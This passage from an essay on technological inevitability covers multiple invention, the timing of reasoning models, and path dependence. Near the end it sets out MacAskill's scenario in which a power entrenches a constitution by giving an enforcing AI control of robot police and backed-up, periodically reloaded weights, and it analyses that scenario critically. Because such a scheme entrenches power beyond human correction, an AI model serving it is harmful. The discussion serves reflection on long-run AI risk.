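| Evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | Lasting new technical terms that several papers introduced in the same year | 5.6%, probably too high |
| US patents, 1998–2014 | Applications in official disputes over who invented first | 0.02% |

For scientific papers, Clancy settles on 2–3%. Suppose a researcher drops an idea, and the chance p that somebody else publishes it stays the same every year. The chance that nobody has published it after twenty years is

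(1 − p)^20

By this estimate, a paper that went missing today would have a 67% chance of still being missing after 20 years if p is 2% a year, and a 54% chance if p is 3%. The average wait is 1/p, or 50 and 33 years respectively.

Important discoveries attract more researchers. In structural biology, Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein predicted how often other scientists would cite work on each protein, using only facts known before the work began. Many more teams worked on the proteins with high predicted citations, and the most popular group of related proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If an important idea has a 10% chance of being discovered each year, the chance that it is still missing falls to 12% after twenty years. Clancy concludes that major discoveries are robust to small changes in history, but minor ones are not. Ideas whose importance nobody sees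 until later are most at risk of being missed, because few people are looking for them.

*How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (Potter, 2025) examined about 190 historic inventions from 1800 to 1970 and found more than one plausibly independent effort for 105 of them, and more than one success or near-success for 72. Potter counts generously, including workable designs that nobody built, such as Julius Lilienfeld's 1926 patent for a kind of transistor. But he tried to exclude copies, such as Thomas Hancock's process for hardening rubber, which Hancock began working on only after he had examined a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber.

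Lemley argues in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that if patents should reward only what others in the field could not have invented, the US should grant very few of them, instead of 200,000 a year. His argument is hard to reconcile with the 0.02% in the table, but official disputes probably miss most parallel work. INSEAD Knowledge points out that a patent rewards only one team even when several had the same idea, so a team that is behind has good reason to stop before it files anything.

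Potter later asked Claude to estimate when each invention had first become possible. According to the extract in (Roughly) Daily, 90% of the 166 inventions Claude could date appeared within 50 years of becoming straightforward to make. Three-quarters of those invented after 1900 appeared within ten years. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) notes, for example, that the aeroplane had to wait for an engine powerful enough for its weight. Claude's estimates are guesses, and no such list can include useful inventions that nobody has made yet.

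Periods when scientists were isolated from each other come closer to a second run of history. During the First World War, scientists' citations of papers from the other side fell by 85%, and Clancy reports that the subjects of the two sides' papers drifted further apart each year. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole fields that Americans barely studied. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he learned from a Soviet colleague that mathematicians there had done a lot of work on such problems. Yet it is far from clear that the quality of mathematics changed much when the two communities reunited. Perhaps both already had the most important results, though some of those may have spread between them earlier.

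### What simultaneous invention leaves open

If two teams work independently and finish a year apart, that is good evidence that the invention would have appeared about a year later without the first team. However, both teams may have relied on the same earlier step. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each ran a jet engine in 1937, but both needed good compressors and steel that could withstand great heat. If a single lucky person had made one of those possible, we could not infer from the close finish how much later the jet engine might have appeared without that person.

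Simultaneous invention is also poor evidence that a technology had to take the form it did. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* attributes the electric motor in household refrigerators to the electricity industry's influence over consumers decades ago. Gas-burning refrigerators were a real alternative.

Whether people will widely use an invention is even less certain. Kevin Kelly, on his technology blog The Technium, treats an invention's first appearance as close to inevitable, but not its wide adoption. Drago notes in *Technocalvinism* that people in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys and built long, straight roads, but had no carts. Some historians blame the lack of suitable animals, but Drago replies that people could have pushed wheelbarrows. This example also weakens the argument from isolated civilisations. Movable type existed in China centuries before Johannes Gutenberg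 used it in Europe, but it changed Europe far more, partly because a printer there needed a few dozen characters instead of thousands.

### Delay, order and coordination

A delay can last longer than the lives of the people who caused it. China kept silk-making from spreading west for centuries, although foreigners had a strong incentive to learn it. Conceding that delay is possible therefore matters more than Barnett and colleagues suggest.

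Drago argues that people can also choose the order in which technologies arrive. For instance, a society could develop defences against cyberattacks before better means of attack. His main case is renewable energy, which governments subsidised long before it could compete with coal and oil on price. Even if cheap solar panels would have come eventually, as a determinist could argue, getting them twenty years earlier has a lasting effect on the climate, because much of the carbon dioxide from burning coal stays in the air for centuries.

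He also objects that the determinist claim is unfalsifiable. If a society abandons a technology, a determinist can always decide that its advantages were not overwhelming. Barnett and colleagues do this with human cloning, saying that its benefits would take many decades to arrive. Their explanation may be right, but a fair test of the determinist claim would measure a technology's advantages before anyone knew whether people would adopt it.

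A different objection is that the failed bans come from a world in which rival states could rarely trust or check one another, and humanity's capacity to coordinate can change. Barnett and colleagues cite nuclear weapons as a technology too useful to forgo. States built them but have since cut the total far below its Cold War peak, and none has used one in war since 1945. The new US-China channel for reporting AI incidents adds a little to the capacity to coordinate, but the lack of any independent check on training runs limits it. It is an open question whether coordination will improve faster than AI does, and past inventions offer little help in answering it.

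Much of this dispute arises because the two sides' claims are about different quantities. Barnett and colleagues mostly discuss which technologies will eventually exist, and they grant that societies can delay and regulate them. Drago focuses on order, timing and use, and grants that inventions build on earlier ones and that several people often reach the same one at about the same time. Clancy argues in *Are Technologies Inevitable?* that policy can probably greatly affect the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but that the major kinds tend to appear eventually. This position is compatible with most of what both sides say.

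They do disagree about whether AI that assists workers can compete with AI that replaces them. Evidence about telephones and aluminium cannot settle this, because both kinds of AI can exist and the disagreement is about which one people will use. Barnett and colleagues also conclude that society should hurry towards full automation, but this does not follow from its being inevitable. In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller, who considers himself a determinist, compares how British rule ended in different countries. Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, whereas in India millions of people lost their homes and hundreds of thousands died. Independence may have been certain in all three, but how it happened mattered enormously.

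### Reasoning models

The determinists' example from AI is GPT-4. Barnett and colleagues infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train such a model first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. That two-year gap is very short by the standards of Potter's list, but the computing power of the largest AI training runs grows about 25-fold in two years. Inventions that a historian would call roughly simultaneous may therefore be several generations of models apart.

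Four companies released strong reasoning models between September 2024 and March 2025, but these were not independent inventions. OpenAI came first, and although it kept its method secret, it announced that reinforcement learning and longer thinking raised its model's scores. Its rivals then knew that the approach worked, which made it much less risky to try.

There is some evidence that other labs were already close to building reasoning models. In February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released its first, DeepSeek published the reinforcement-learning algorithm it later used for its reasoning model R1. Moonshot AI released a reasoning model trained with a broadly similar method on the same day as R1. Without OpenAI, reasoning models would therefore probably have come later, perhaps by months or a year, but not by decades.

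This estimate is conditional on everything the companies shared. All of them built on the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Drago says the choice to publish it did not maximise Google's profit. He adds that OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donors who expected no return, and that most people there did not expect ChatGPT to succeed. He concludes that such choices brought general AI decades closer.

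No single invention or product seems to have determined the course of AI. Researchers were already using attention, the transformer's central mechanism, for translation in 2014, so if the transformer had not been invented when it was, others would probably have found a similar design within a few years. ChatGPT more plausibly affected when investment rose. Chip sales surged in 2023 and did not fall back, so if the first popular chatbot had appeared a year later, the surge might have come a year later too.

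The companies also released the same invention in different forms. DeepSeek published R1's weights and let users read its reasoning in full, while OpenAI kept its model's weights private and showed users only a summary of the reasoning. The method required neither choice. If DeepSeek had come first, other companies might have found it harder to hide their models' reasoning.

### Decisions and births

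Some events depend on one person's decision, with no equivalent of a second inventor who would have produced the same result. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack. His superiors might also have doubted the warning, but they would have had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Vasili Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine, refused to agree to launch a nuclear torpedo while American ships dropped depth charges around it.

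A nuclear war would have set back every laboratory at once. The evidence on multiple discovery comes from societies that survived, so it cannot show that technology would have followed the same course whatever these men did. Both men could also deliberately influence the outcome, because they were near a threshold, knew it, and could foresee the main consequence of each option.

By contrast, most small events change history, but no one can say how. For example, about 100 million genetically distinct sperm compete to fertilise an egg, so if a couple is delayed by a few minutes, they will almost certainly have a genetically different child. That child affects when other people meet and have children, so those people have different children too. After enough generations, nearly everyone alive may be someone who would not have existed without the delay.

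The replacements would resemble siblings of the people who actually lived, and siblings can differ greatly. About half the time they would be of the other sex, which is enough to change a royal succession. Farming and industry might still have developed in much the same way. Somebody else would eventually have discovered relativity if Albert Einstein had never lived, but nobody but Fyodor Dostoevsky would have written *The Brothers Karamazov*. It seems that other people would also have developed language models eventually, though they would probably not have founded the same laboratories, with the same principles and quarrels.

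People can still try to improve the future despite this fragility. Someone who pays for mosquito nets changes who will be born a generation later, but has no reason to expect those people to be better or worse than the ones they replace. Since the unpredictable effects don't favour either choice, the donor can decide based on the predictable one, which is fewer deaths from malaria. Similarly, a casino can profit from a small edge without predicting any single hand of cards.

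### Whether effects wash out

Even predictable effects might fade over the centuries, and then there would be little point in trying to shape the distant future beyond ensuring that humanity survives. The philosopher William MacAskill answers this objection in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, defines path dependence as a property of processes that are contingent and irreversible. MacAskill looks for effects that could easily have turned out otherwise, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's future, and predictably make that future better or worse.

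He accepts that few past events have had such effects. In his view, this is because rulers die, their successors hold different values, and rebels, foreign rivals and new technologies upset their plans. Advanced AI could remove these causes of change. He describes how a dominant power could preserve a constitution indefinitely:

1. It trains an AI to understand the constitution and to make enforcing it the AI's goal.
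2. It gives that AI control over the robots and other AI systems that serve as police and army.
3. It stores copies of the AI's weights in several places, so that no accident can destroy them all.
4. As the AI learns and changes, it reloads the original copy to check that later versions have kept the same goal.

Power and values could also persist without a constitution. People who live indefinitely could keep power indefinitely, and designers could give new digital minds the values of the designers' own time. If defending a star system is much easier than conquering one, whoever first settles it could hold it permanently.

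Rulers would not need permanent control from the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that secures its position for 10 years, uses those years to secure the next 20, and uses those to secure the next 40. Suppose it has a 10% risk of losing power in the first period. If the risk stays at 10% in every period, the chance of surviving twenty of them is 12%. If the government halves the risk each time, its chance of never losing power is about 81%:

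0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 0.81

A small early advantage in holding power could become permanent if the risk of losing it falls fast enough. In the past, that risk has not fallen fast enough, because new weapons eventually overcame even castles and trenches. MacAskill isn't certain the future will be different, but he expects events this century to remove about a third of the uncertainty about how good the long-run future will be.

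His argument is more convincing about persistence than about anyone's ability to choose what persists. Copying an AI's weights preserves them exactly, but its makers also need the AI to apply the constitution as they intended in situations they never imagined. Anthropic's attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Reloading the original AI would not reveal such a failure if the original had never faced those situations either. A government could therefore make its rules permanent and still get a future it did not intend.
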